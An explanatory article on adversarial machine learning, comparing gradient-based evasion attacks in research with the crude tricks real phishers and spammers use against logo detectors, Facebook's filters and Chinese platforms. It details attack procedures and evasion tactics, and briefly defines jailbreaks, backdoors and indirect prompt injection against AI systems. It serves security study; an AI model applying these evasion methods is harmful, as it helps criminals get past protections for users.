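# Adversarial machine learning in research papers and in real attacks

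## How attacks on machine learning work and what they demand of the attacker

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and of defences against them. A machine-learning (ML) model is a program that has learned a task from examples, such as telling spam from ordinary mail or recognising a face. In many of the best-known attacks in the research literature, the attacker uses the model's own mathematics to calculate which small change to an input will fool it. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) puts the field's output at more than 2,300 papers in six years. People who defend products describe a different kind of attacker. In July 2022, researchers and practitioners met at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, for a week-long seminar called *Security of Machine Learning*. Attendees from industry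 kept saying "Real attackers guess", according to the slides that Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) made for their paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022). If they are right, much of the research prepares defenders for a kind of attacker they will seldom face. But they may be right about only some targets, and defenders would then need to know which ones.

### Scores, thresholds and gradients

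A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes. Software first turns the input, say an email, into a list of numbers called features, such as how often each word occurs, how many links the message contains and how old the sender's domain is. The model computes a score from these features and compares it with a threshold to choose a class. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) writes the score as g(x) and puts the threshold at zero. An input that scores below zero passes as legitimate, and any other is labeled malicious. Harmless files vastly outnumber harmful ones, so makers of malware detectors often set the threshold cautiously to avoid false alarms, according to *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018). An attacker then doesn't have to lower a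 malicious file's score as much to get it past the detector.

Evasion means changing an input so that a deployed model misjudges it. The attacker has to push the score across the threshold without spoiling whatever the input is for, so it helps to know which changes move the score most. The gradient shows this by listing how much the model's output changes when each input value changes slightly. (Training uses a different gradient, taken with respect to the model's weights, which are the internal numbers it learns.) For a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, the gradient is the list of weights.

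Suppose a linear classifier has 1,000 features, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and gives a malicious input a score of 1.5. The attacker can change each feature by at most 0.02. An attacker who knows the weights lowers every feature with a positive weight and raises every feature with a negative one. Each change reduces the score by 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, so all 1,000 reduce it by 2, to −0.5, and the input passes. If the attacker instead chooses each direction by coin toss, each change still shifts the score by 0.002, but about half the shifts raise it and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The total shift is zero on average, with a typical size of 0.002 × √1000, or about 0.06, which is roughly a thirtieth of the shift from knowing the weights. Repeating the random attack would not realistically get this input through.

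*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a general formula for how far an attacker can shift the output of a linear model. If the model has n features with weights of average size m, and the attacker can change each feature by at most ε, the largest possible shift is ε × m × n. The shift grows with the number of features even though the limit on each change stays the same. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output.

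Neural networks are not linear, and their gradient differs from one input to the next. Anyone who holds the network can nevertheless compute it quickly, using the same procedure (backpropagation) that trains the network. Goodfellow and his co-authors turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, y its correct label and θ the model's weights. J is the loss, which is large when the model is wrong, and ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the sign of each component of the gradient. The attacker adds η to x, which moves every feature by ε in the direction that increases the loss. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε at 0.25, the method raised the error rate to 99.9% for a simple classifier and 89.4% for a neural network, although people could still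 read the digits.

One large step is imprecise because the gradient is exact only at the point where the attacker computed it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its fast-gradient-sign version lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network behaves less linearly along the attack direction than along a random one. This undercuts Goodfellow's claim that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, though the attack works. Iterated attacks handle the nonlinearity by taking many small steps. After each step, the attacker recomputes the gradient and, if the total change exceeds the limit, moves the input back to the nearest allowed point. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits Kurakin and colleagues with the iterated version of the fast gradient sign method in 2016, but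 the 2013 attack by Biggio's group already worked in much the same way.

Biggio's group also found that following the gradient can lead to inputs unlike anything in the training data, where the score is unreliable. To avoid this, they added a term to the attack's objective that pulls the input towards known legitimate samples. With this term, which they called mimicry, the attacker usually has to change the input more to get the same drop in score.

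### Getting the gradient, or doing without it

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals and can compute the gradient directly. Developers have this access to their own models, and so does anyone who downloads a model whose code and weights are public. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs.

In a query attack, the attacker sends many inputs to a model and learns from its outputs, which can be enough without any access to the model's internals. The simplest method for the 1,000-feature classifier takes 1,001 queries. The attacker submits the original input once, then submits it 1,000 more times with a different feature nudged each time. The changes in the score give the gradient. If the classifier is linear, these queries reveal every weight, so the attacker never has to repeat them. A neural network's gradient varies from point to point,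 so an iterated attack of ten steps would need about ten times as many queries. This method also requires the product to return a score, and many return only a verdict. A nudge of 0.02 seldom flips a verdict, so the attacker must first find an input close to the threshold and work from there.

Researchers have found methods that need far fewer queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* cites reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries against image classifiers, whose inputs have many more than 1,000 features. The same paper tried such attacks on commercial cloud services and found them less effective than the literature suggests. It attributes the difference to common mistakes in how researchers measure the attacks. A query attack also does not have to estimate a gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker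 who makes random changes, keeps whichever scores best and repeats, which still requires feedback.

A defender can limit the feedback an attacker gets. A thousand nearly identical inputs from one account look odd. A working group at Dagstuhl observed that a provider who limits query rates and bans accounts for sending slightly altered copies forces the attacker to open many accounts (*Security of Machine Learning*, the seminar report by Biggio, Carlini and colleagues). The defender then faces the familiar problem of detecting fake accounts. Some targets give attackers no feedback at all. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot normally query a network intrusion detector, and judges blind changes that need neither knowledge nor queries to be the most practical attack there.

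An attacker who has neither access to the target model nor useful answers from it can still compute gradients on another model and use the resulting attack on the target. This is called a transfer attack. Biggio's group described the procedure in 2013. The attacker collects data resembling the target's training data, trains a substitute model on it, runs the white-box attack on the substitute and sends the result to the target. If the target answers some queries, its outputs make better training labels than the true labels, because the substitute should copy the target's mistakes too. The attacker still needs to know roughly which features the target uses and what kind of model it is.

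Attacks also become less effective when transferred to another model. In one of Goodfellow's tests, examples computed on a second digit-reading network caused an error rate of 40.9% on the original network, compared with 89.4% for examples computed directly on that kind of network. The second network was not an ordinary substitute, because it had undergone adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs so that it resists them. Still, a success rate of about 40% is enough for an attacker who can send thousands of messages.

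Papers use the terms "white-box" and "black-box" inconsistently. Apruzzese and colleagues found one paper that uses "white box" for an attacker who lacks the training data, and another that calls almost the same attacker "gray-box". A third describes its black-box attacker, in a single sentence, as having no access to the target model and as having access to it through a programming interface. Apruzzese and colleagues would prefer that papers drop these terms and state what the attacker knows about each component, and whether he can read it, write to it or only query it.

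### From a list of numbers to a working file

The arithmetic above changes features, the list of numbers that represents an object to the model. Attackers, however, work with real objects: they send emails, files and web pages, or stand in front of a camera. Researchers call the list of numbers the feature space and the world of real objects the problem space. Many attacks that succeed in the feature space have no counterpart in the problem space, because they require impossible changes, such as adding 0.02 of a word to an email.

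*SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) describes this process for detectors of phishing sites, the fake login pages that steal passwords. Preprocessing turns a website into features, and the model uses them to classify the site. Suppose one feature is the share of links that lead to other domains, and the gradient indicates that lowering it would help the page evade detection. The phisher cannot set that value directly, so he has to add internal links to the page. This also changes the number of links and the length of the code, which may be features with their own weights. The page must still look like the site it imitates and collect passwords. An intruder with access to the detector's data pipeline could edit the features directly, but would already have broken into the defender's systems.

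Biggio's group built one such restriction into their mathematics. In their PDF setting, the attacker may add content but not remove it, because removing content is liable to break the file. The attacker can therefore use the gradient only where it points towards adding something. Even so, fewer than ten injected keywords were enough to get malicious PDFs past a linear detector, according to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018).

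Attacks with physical objects demand even more of the attacker. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks on deployed products with millions of users, made with full access to the products' workings. An attacker who can send pixels directly to a cloud vision service can replace the whole picture. If the system has its own camera, the attacker needs a projector, or a printed pattern whose design requires knowledge of the model's internals. On video, such objects had an effect in some frames but not in others.

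### Attacks other than evasion

Evasion changes an input and leaves the model as it is. Poisoning tampers with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. It can reduce the model's accuracy in general, or it can insert a backdoor, which *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris) describes as letting the attacker control the model by including a special key in the input.

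In model extraction, an attacker copies a model's behaviour by collecting its outputs and training another model on them. The attacker may want the copy itself, to avoid the expense of building such a model, or may use it as the substitute in a transfer attack.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its maker trained it to refuse. The attacker is the user, who may need only a chat window and persuasive wording.

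In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in content that an AI system will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the system follows them instead of the user's instructions. The attacker does not need an account on the system, because the victim's assistant fetches the text.

### The model and the product around it

The attacks described so far target the model, but an attacker faces a whole ML system, which also includes rules, filters, rate limits, account checks and human reviewers. Some inputs never reach the model. Many intrusion detectors, for example, handle traffic that matches a known attack signature without using machine learning. Apruzzese and colleagues call some systems "invisible" because the people subject to them may not learn whether, when or why anything happened. A spammer whose post disappears cannot tell whether the model flagged the picture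 or another check flagged the account, and so does not know what to change.

The parts of a system around the model can also be easier to attack than the model itself. When Evtimov's team attacked its own company's products, the weakness was often in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, and a more accurate model would not have fixed it. Apruzzese's paper discusses an attack by Xiao and colleagues that exploits a preprocessing step, so that the model receives a different picture from the one the attacker submitted. The attack succeeds even though the model correctly labels the picture it receives. But even with access to every parameter, Evtimov's team seldom succeeded on the first attempt, which is a reason for a system to stop answering after several suspicious inputs.

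Evtimov's attacks were demonstrations, which researchers or hired testers carry out, sometimes on a live product, to show that something can be done. A field attack comes from someone who wants its result, such as money, access or influence. A demonstration establishes that an attack is possible and perhaps what it took a skilled team, but only field attacks are direct evidence of how often anyone does it for gain. In the talk *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini, a Google researcher, asked "Do we have real attacks yet?" and judged published work on three criteria: new ideas, a real system, and the threat model (a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do). Much of the work met the first criterion but missed at least one of the others. Work on ad blocking met all three.

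### When an attack is worth the trouble

Attack cost covers everything an attacker spends, including labour, skill, computing, lost accounts and the risk of getting caught. Someone who wants a result and not a publication will attack when

chance of success × gain > attack cost

and, where several methods pass this test, will choose the one that leaves the most over. Some invented figures show how it works. A spam campaign earns $500 if it gets through. Rewording the message by hand costs $20 and works one time in five, for an expected $100 and a surplus of $80. Hiring a specialist to build a gradient-based tool costs $2,000 and works nine times in ten, for an expected $450. The specialist loses money, although the tool is far better at beating the filter. Over ten campaigns the answer changes. Rewording leaves $800, while the tool brings in $4,500 and leaves $2,500, provided the filter does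 not change in the meantime. So the rule does not always favour the crude method. It favours it where gains are small, where defenders update often, or where guessing already succeeds often enough.

The Dagstuhl working group considered several measures of what an attack requires, including queries, computing and knowledge of the model. It settled on the number of queries as a useful measure in most settings, largely because the others are so hard to quantify. The group also noted that difficulty depends on the attacker's goal. A pirate who must get one particular film past a copyright filter faces the typical difficulty, whereas somebody who wants to get any nude image through needs only the easiest case. Two members of the group, David Freeman of Facebook and Kevin Roundy of NortonLifeLock, co-wrote *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, which argues that query counts alone miss the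 time and expertise behind an attack. The later paper is more convincing on this point, since wages make up nearly the whole cost in the example above. It also quotes Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that the optimisation "is not the expensive part" and that the money goes into engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with no recognisable watermark.

Defenders can try to change any term in the rule. Security engineers have long called the effort needed to break into a system its work factor. Evtimov's paper takes this principle from a 1975 article by Saltzer and Schroeder. It implies that a defence can be breakable as long as breaking it takes more effort than it is worth to the attacker.

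### Spammers and good words

The contest between attackers and machine learning began with spam filters. Early learned filters weighted each word by how often it appeared in spam and in legitimate mail, so spammers padded their messages with words common in legitimate mail. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) described this as one of the most common tricks in use.

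Researchers began to formalise the problem the year before. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues objected that nearly all data-mining methods assumed the data would not change, although in spam or fraud detection an adversary changes it on purpose and a filter can deteriorate soon after release. They treated the problem as a game in which the classifier is adjusted for the adversary's best reply. To compute that reply, they assumed an adversary who knew the classifier perfectly. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), called that assumption unrealistic and asked how much an attacker could find out from outside. They gave efficient procedures for reverse-engineering linear classifiers and tested them on spam data. They also assigned each feature a penalty per unit of change, an early version of attack cost.

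Their good-word experiments are directly relevant to the guessing that practitioners discussed at Dagstuhl. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reported that a passive spammer, who gets no feedback from the filter, gained nothing against one common type of filter by adding random or merely common words. Most such words have little weight or a weight with the wrong sign, much like the coin tosses in the 1,000-feature example. Words typical of legitimate mail and rare in spam worked better. In a linear filter, those words have the most favourable weights, so a spammer who uses knowledge of office email to pick them approximates the gradient without computing it.

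From 2013, researchers turned to gradients. Earlier evasion work had dealt with linear classifiers and a few closely related ones. Biggio's group developed a method that works on any classifier whose score has a gradient, including neural networks, and tested it mainly on malicious PDFs. In the same year, Szegedy and colleagues reported that minute changes to a picture could make an image classifier mislabel it, and most of the later literature built on that finding. No real attack had prompted their work. According to Carlini, Szegedy's group was studying how well networks generalise from the examples they have seen, while a parallel line of work considered security.

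## Phishing pages that slipped past a commercial detector

Phishing allows an unusually direct comparison between the attacks researchers compute and the ones criminals use. One group of researchers has published a method for computing changes to brand logos that stop detectors from recognising them. Another has examined live phishing pages that a security company's detector could not classify with confidence. A phishing page must also deceive a person after it gets past the detector, and researchers have run user studies to measure which altered pages do both.

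### How logo-based detectors work

Lists of known phishing addresses do not help against a page that went online an hour ago. Newer detectors rely on a mismatch that the phisher can hardly avoid: the page has to look like a well-known company's, but it cannot sit on that company's domain. Lee, Xin and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking logo-based phishing website detectors with adversarial perturbations*, describe the procedure:

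1. The software takes a screenshot of the page and cuts out the logo.
2. A neural network compares the logo with a reference list of logos from protected brands and gives each brand a score.
3. If the highest score is above a threshold, the detector assigns the page to that brand and checks the domain. A page with PayPal's logo on a domain that does not belong to PayPal counts as phishing.
4. If no score reaches the threshold, the detector treats the page as harmless.

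Several detectors calculate the score as a cosine similarity. The network turns each logo into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and the score for two vectors a and b is

a · b / (|a| |b|)

The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Phishpedia, a research detector, uses this score with a threshold of 0.83. A related detector, PhishIntention, also reads the letters in the logo and checks whether the page asks for login details. VisualPhishNet compares the whole screenshot rather than the logo.

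The last step lets pages with unrecognised logos through, because the web contains far more companies than any reference list and blocking them all would make the detector unusable. A phisher using PayPal's logo therefore only has to bring its highest similarity score below the threshold, not make it match another company's logo. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Facebook logo on a phishing page that scored 0.78 with Phishpedia, just too low to trigger an alarm. PhishIntention, which can recognise the text in a logo, scored the same one at 0.92.

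### A computed attack on logos

Lee and colleagues trained a second neural network, called a generator, to make logos unrecognisable to detectors but not to people. The generator takes a genuine logo and produces a faint pattern. Software limits the strength of this pattern and adds it to the logo pixel by pixel. During training, a logo-recognition model with fixed weights examines the result and outputs a probability pᵢ for each protected brand i. The training target for each brand is

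p′ᵢ = min(pᵢ, 0.5)

The generator therefore learns to lower any probability above 0.5 and leave the others unchanged. The recognition models in the study accepted a brand only at probabilities above 0.8, so a logo that reaches the 0.5 target is well below the threshold for recognition.

The attacker trains the generator using gradients from a recognition model they own, so this is a transfer attack. Lee's team do assume that the attacker can tell whether a page got through, for instance from how many visits it gets.

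The team tested the altered logos on four recognition models that covered 181 brands. One was a version of Phishpedia's network that its developers had hardened against gradient-based attacks. The team set the thresholds so that each model misclassified only one in 1,000 unprotected logos as a protected brand. When the attacker trained on the same model the defender used, about 95% of the altered logos escaped recognition. An attacker who did not know the defender's model did worse, but the best of the three generators got at least 42% of its logos past each model.

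The attack required little computing. Training the most effective generator took 744 minutes, a little over 12 hours, on a machine with one consumer graphics card. Altering a logo then took about 0.7 seconds. This is consistent with the remark by Sophos's Konstantin Berlin that the optimisation is not the main expense, although these times exclude the hours that several specialists spent designing the method.

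Lee's team tried adversarial training, replacing between 30% and 70% of one model's training logos with altered ones. The original generator's success rate fell from above 80% to below 20%. But when the team trained new generators against the hardened versions of the model, the success rate rose to about 90% against the version with the fewest altered logos and 60% against the one with the most.

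### Nine thousand uncertain pages

Apruzzese and colleagues wanted to know whether criminals attack machine learning systems the way research papers do. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident that involved gradients. They then asked a well-known security company for data from its working deep learning phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages. Their scores lay close to the decision boundary, so human experts had to sort them.

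Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* how such uncertain pages accumulate at a company they call Sigma. Sigma's detector has two thresholds. It blocks pages that score above the upper one and treats pages below the lower one as harmless. Pages in between are queued for security analysts, and users can open them in the meantime. Sigma accepts this because it wants to avoid false alarms, and it uses the analysts' verdicts on difficult pages to improve the detector.

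The vast majority of the 9,000 pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. A poster by Apruzzese and colleagues attributes most of the failures to "natural" changes that the developers could not have predicted. The phishers behind those pages need not have tried to evade anything. The team then selected 100 of the remaining pages, and two researchers went through them by hand to infer what the phisher had done to get past the detector. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, reprint the counts:

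| Inferred tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No visual logo | 13 |
| Different visual logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Background patterns | 8 |
| Obscured "Log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tactics. Anyone with basic image-editing software could make these changes, and according to the presentation slides, phishers have known such techniques for decades.

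The slides end by returning to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients, with the answer "We cannot prove it (yet)". The researchers had the phishing pages but no access to the people who made them. A blurry logo could be a deliberate trick or just a bad copy, and Yuan's team point out that one would have to ask the phisher to be certain. The poster calls this a *probatio diabolica*, a legal term for a proof that nobody can realistically supply.

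The study's method also makes computed attacks hard to find. Lee's generator produces patterns that people barely notice, so two researchers looking at screenshots could easily miss one. And if the company's queue works like Sigma's, it holds only pages with middling scores. Analysts would never see an attack that pushed a page's score below the lower threshold. They would also miss a crude trick that did the same, so the queue is weak evidence of how the two compare in frequency. The queued pages do show that blurring, cropping and retyping can be enough to trouble a commercial deep-learning detector.

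### Missing, restyled and outdated logos

Ji's team had a larger sample and could run the detectors themselves. They collected 451,514 real phishing pages from addresses reported between July 2021 and July 2023 and tested seven detectors on them. Phishpedia caught 88% of the phishing pages that imitated brands on its reference list, but only 70% of all the phishing pages. It also flagged 16% of 2,500 legitimate pages, a rate too high for any browser. PhishIntention flagged none of the legitimate pages but caught 53% of the phishing pages.

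Phishpedia caught 88% of these pages after a small update to its reference list, up from 74% before. The researchers had extended the list from 3,064 logos to 3,167, mostly to cover redesigns.

To find out why detectors failed, Ji and colleagues sampled 1,000 missed pages for each of six detectors and reviewed all 6,000 by hand. In 736 of Phishpedia's 1,000 failures, the reviewers saw an obvious difference from what the detector was built to match. The logo was out of date on 194 pages, had a different background on 157, was missing from 88 and had different colours on 58. Other phishers had changed the font, put the brand name in capitals or added text. These categories overlap heavily with those from the company's queue. They are equally weak evidence of intent, since a phisher who reuses an old copy of a login page gets an outdated logo without trying.

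Of PhishIntention's 1,000 missed pages, 377 had a logo that looked right and that the software had found. All but 28 of these pages lacked something else the detector requires, such as a request for login details, which a page that sends victims elsewhere through a QR code does not make. Better resistance to computed logos would not have caught these pages.

The study also found possible signs of computed attacks. Ji's team examined 206 pages that Phishpedia had missed even though the logo looked genuine. Of these, 190 had similarity scores between 0.6 and the threshold of 0.83. For one Facebook logo, the team used a tool that estimates which parts of an image influence a model. The results suggested that the changes were in places where they would affect the model but attract little human attention. The researchers write that such findings "could indicate potential adversarial manipulation".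 The evidence is weak because every missed logo scores below the threshold by definition, and ordinary poor copies would tend to fall just short of it. All 206 logos also scored below 0.7 on a standard measure of structural similarity to the genuine logo, on which an exact copy scores 1. A faint computed pattern would normally leave that score much closer to 1. Most of these logos are more likely to be old versions or bad copies.

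Ji's team then compared crude and computed changes directly. They altered the logos in screenshots of 110 brands' real pages and paired the screenshots with look-alike domains, such as Facebook's name spelled with zeros. Phishpedia detected the following shares:

| Change to the logo | Pages detected |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7% |
| Rotated | 65.9% |
| Computed changes, five methods combined | 58.8% |
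| Letters switched between upper and lower case | 35.6% |
| Different font | 34.7% |
| Blurred | 32.2% |
| Different colours | 17.9% |
| Removed | 11.4% |

Lee's method was the strongest computed attack and reduced detection to 52.7%. Phishpedia missed about a fifth of the pages it would otherwise have caught, well below the 42% minimum in Lee's own tests on isolated logos. The comparison is somewhat unfair to computed attacks, because Ji's team calculated the changes on one model and used them on the others. An attacker with the detector's weights would do better. Computed changes also leave the logo intact for the victim, whereas removing it makes the page less convincing.

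More recent pages suggest that many phishers don't need to alter their pages to evade detection. Yuan, Rado and colleagues, in *I can’t recognize (yet)*, collected 991 live phishing pages in May 2025 and ran PhishIntention on them unchanged. It flagged 125, or 13%. The rest imitated brands outside its reference list or were too recent for it. The pages covered 162 brands, only 48 of which were on the list. The team also found that a simple trick with page-load timing defeats logo-based detectors without using gradients. A company that had supplied data for an earlier study has trouble with badly timed screenshots, though slow pages can cause that without an attack.

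Phishers can also keep the detector from seeing the page at all, in which case they don't need a logo computed to fool it. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied messages that employees of five companies reported over ten months, all of which had passed every security layer. They had to build their own analysis system to get around cloaking, in which a site shows automated scanners different content than it shows victims.

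### The 2021 evasion contest

The 2021 anti-phishing challenge of MLSEC, a machine-learning security competition, provides some evidence of how much effort evasion takes. Contestants had to get phishing pages past a detector whose internals they could not see, using as few queries as possible. Apruzzese and colleagues found from the records that the winning team had used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both teams relied only on their expertise in the subject, not on adversarial machine learning.

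The teams submitted their solutions in the reverse order, with the third-placed team first and the winners last. By the number of queries, the usual measure in research papers, the winners' attack was nearly twice as efficient as the third-placed team's. But at a hypothetical price of one cent per query, the 288 queries they saved would be worth $2.88, enough to pay for a few minutes of a specialist's time. A phisher whose pages may be blocklisted within days would probably prefer the attack that was ready first.

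The dates only roughly indicate how much work each team did, since a team that submitted late may have started late or worked on other things. The rules also rewarded using fewer queries, which gave contestants a reason to spend time reducing them that a criminal would not have. The contest was a demonstration, not a real attack, but it still supports Apruzzese and colleagues' objection to measuring an attacker's effort by queries alone. They have published the contest data and screenshots of the 100 evasive pages, so others can check both analyses.

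### Fooling people as well

In 2024, Yuan, Hao and their co-authors tested whether phishing pages that evade a detector still fool people. They built a detector that reads a page's code and caught 98% of phishing pages in tests. They then altered phishing pages in four ways and kept the ones the detector missed. The alterations were spelling mistakes in the text, small images at the bottom of the page, a password field that showed the password, and a new background picture. They showed screenshots to 470 people in the United States. Half saw unaltered phishing pages and half saw altered ones, in both cases mixed with legitimate pages.

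Participants recognised 51% of the unaltered phishing pages, about the same as guessing. Spelling mistakes raised the figure to 85%. The other three alterations made no statistically significant difference, with recognition rates between 50% and 56%. A new background changes far more of the picture than a few misspelt words, yet only 4% of the comments on pages with a new background mentioned it. Most researchers who work on images try to keep changes too small to see, but a phisher can make visible changes as long as the victim finds nothing odd about them.

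These figures allow a rough estimate of what an alteration is worth. A phishing page succeeds only if it passes the detector and then fools the visitor:

chance of success = chance of passing the detector × chance of fooling the visitor

An unaltered page has a 2% chance of passing this detector and fools 49% of the people who see it, so it would fool about 1% of its targets overall. If altered pages always passed, a misspelt one would fool 15% and one with a new background about half. Misspelling is therefore still worthwhile for a phisher with no better option, though it fools less than a third as many people as the new background, the best alteration. The need to convince people limits which alterations are useful, but phishers still have a reason to make them.

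The study also included 28 of the 100 pages from the security company's queue. Participants recognised 63% of these as phishing, significantly more than of the unaltered pages. The evasion itself may not be the reason, because these pages came from a different collection, covered fewer brands and may have been worse made. The participants' comments suggest poor workmanship. They mentioned text in 22% of their comments on these pages and the layout in 18%, but the logo in only 9%, although altered logos and company names made up much of the researchers' list of tactics.

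Unlike real victims, all of these participants knew that they were looking for phishing. Draganovic's team avoided this hint by advertising a survey on how people perceive website content. The 126 participants, most of them in German-speaking countries, saw screenshots of 18 real phishing pages that had got past Sigma's upper threshold. They rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each screenshot showed a popular brand's webpage. The average rating was about 4 overall and about 4.5 for the first five pages. People who described themselves as keen on IT were as trusting as others at the start but became more sceptical later.

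The researchers also showed the most carefully made pages first and the crude ones last, to avoid arousing suspicion early, so the falling ratings may reflect growing suspicion as well as poorer pages. The question was also imprecise, since someone could agree that a screenshot shows a Netflix page without being ready to type in a password. Still, a Netflix page that looked nothing like the original got an average rating of about 3, far below the good imitations. Most of the hundreds of pages Sigma gave the researchers to choose from were poorly made.

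## Spam and banned images on social platforms

A phishing detector often has little to judge besides the page, which the phisher can host on any server. A spammer on a social network has to use the defender's own product, so the company also sees the account, its history and the pace of its posts. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook uses this information to detect spam. Most research on evading spam detectors assumes a single classifier that examines the content, blocks or allows it, and lets the sender see the decision. Facebook treats that kind of classifier as its last line of defence.

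### Facebook's four layers

Take a spammer who posts a pornographic picture with a link. The post has to get through four layers:

1. The automation layer checks whether a script or bot is behind the action. It covers reading as well as posting, and visitors who have not logged in.
2. The access layer checks whether the sender obtained permission to post legitimately. Most malicious activity comes from fake or hijacked accounts.
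3. The activity layer examines how the account behaves, including whom it interacts with, what mix of actions it takes and how fast.
4. The application layer examines the content for nudity, hate speech, gun sales and other banned material that ordinary users also post.

The activity layer works because a single spam post earns so little. Most people who see an advert for fake Ray-Bans don't buy any, so the spammer has to reach a large audience quickly, which ordinary users don't do. A spammer who posts rarely and imitates a normal user is harder to catch, but Facebook accepts missing a few of them because this approach takes a lot of effort and each post still earns very little.

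Every layer can combine deep learning, simpler models and hand-written rules. According to the slides by Apruzzese and colleagues, the deep-learning models that researchers usually attack are most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The layers also share information. If an account looks suspicious but Facebook isn't sure enough to block it, the system may lower the number of posts the account can make. A separate response step then chooses whether to ban the user, remove the post, show a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop bots) or wait to see what happens.

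Freeman of Facebook co-wrote the paper, so the description is first-hand, but it doesn't include figures for how much each layer stops. Apruzzese and colleagues write in a poster that only a small portion of malicious actions get through and that these take huge effort, but outsiders can't check that.

### What a query attack could learn

Suppose the spammer wants to compute a small change that gets the picture past the filter, and sees only whether each upload is blocked. Researchers call this a decision-based attack. A typical one works as follows:

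1. The attacker starts with the banned picture and a very different one that the filter allows.
2. They submit a blend halfway between the two. Depending on the verdict, they continue with one half of the range or the other, and keep halving until they have a picture right at the filter's boundary.
3. They submit many copies of this picture with small random changes. They add up the changes that got through and subtract the ones that didn't. The result approximates the direction of the gradient.
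4. They move the picture in that direction, search for the boundary again closer to the original, and repeat.

At each step, the attacker needs a quick decision on the picture itself. Facebook's automation layer hinders a rapid series of uploads. The attacker can slow down, which makes the attack take days or weeks, or spread the uploads over many accounts, each of which must then get through the access layer.

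Even when attackers get a response, it is hard to interpret. An attacker whose post is removed can't tell which layer flagged it, and if a post stays up, Facebook may only be delaying its removal. Identical posts can also get different responses for reasons the attacker doesn't control.

Misleading verdicts do the most damage to the halving search in step 2, where one wrong answer sends the attacker into the wrong half of the range. The averaging in step 3 is more forgiving. If a share q of the verdicts is wrong at random, the average keeps only 1 − 2q of its signal, and the attacker needs

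1 / (1 − 2q)²

times as many queries for the same precision. With a quarter of the verdicts wrong, that means four times as many. But errors on a platform are unlikely to be random. If Facebook blocks everything from an account it distrusts, the verdicts contain no information about the picture, and more queries from that account won't help.

Facebook's layered defenses make it very difficult to compute an adversarial image using the platform's decisions as feedback, but they don't stop anyone from posting an image computed against another model. This transfer attack needs no feedback from Facebook, though it succeeds less often.

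### Altered pictures on Tieba and Weibo

In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) looked for such pictures on the Chinese forum site Baidu Tieba and the Chinese microblogging service Sina Weibo. Both platforms prohibited explicit images, but advertisers used them to promote sex apps, gambling sites and drugs. Between March and August 2018, the team collected 4,042,698 images from Tieba's 63 most active forums and from comments on popular Weibo accounts. Their software repeatedly checked the newest Tieba posts to collect images before anyone deleted them.

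The team then narrowed the collection down automatically. They kept images containing text or a QR code, because an advert needs contact details. Their software then located the people in each image and checked those regions for explicit content. This step relies on advertisers leaving part of the picture undisguised, since a picture disguised all over would no longer attract customers. Finally, the team ran four detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, on the remaining images and counted only those that at least one detector missed. This left 4,353 images, about one in 930 of the original collection.

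| Alteration | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 2,130 | 48.9% |
| Covering parts of the picture | 1,517 | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 1,083 | 24.9% |
| Blurring | 829 | 19.0% |
| Changed colours | 160 | 3.7% |
| Added texture, such as a brick pattern | 132 | 3.0% |
| Transparency or overlaid pictures | 46 | 1.0% |

Many advertisers combined methods, and 816 images had at least three kinds of alteration. Yahoo's detector caught 40% of the images, Baidu's 36%, Google's 30% and Clarifai's 29%. All four missed 35.6% of the images. These figures make the alterations look more effective than they were, because the team had already discarded every image that all four detectors caught.

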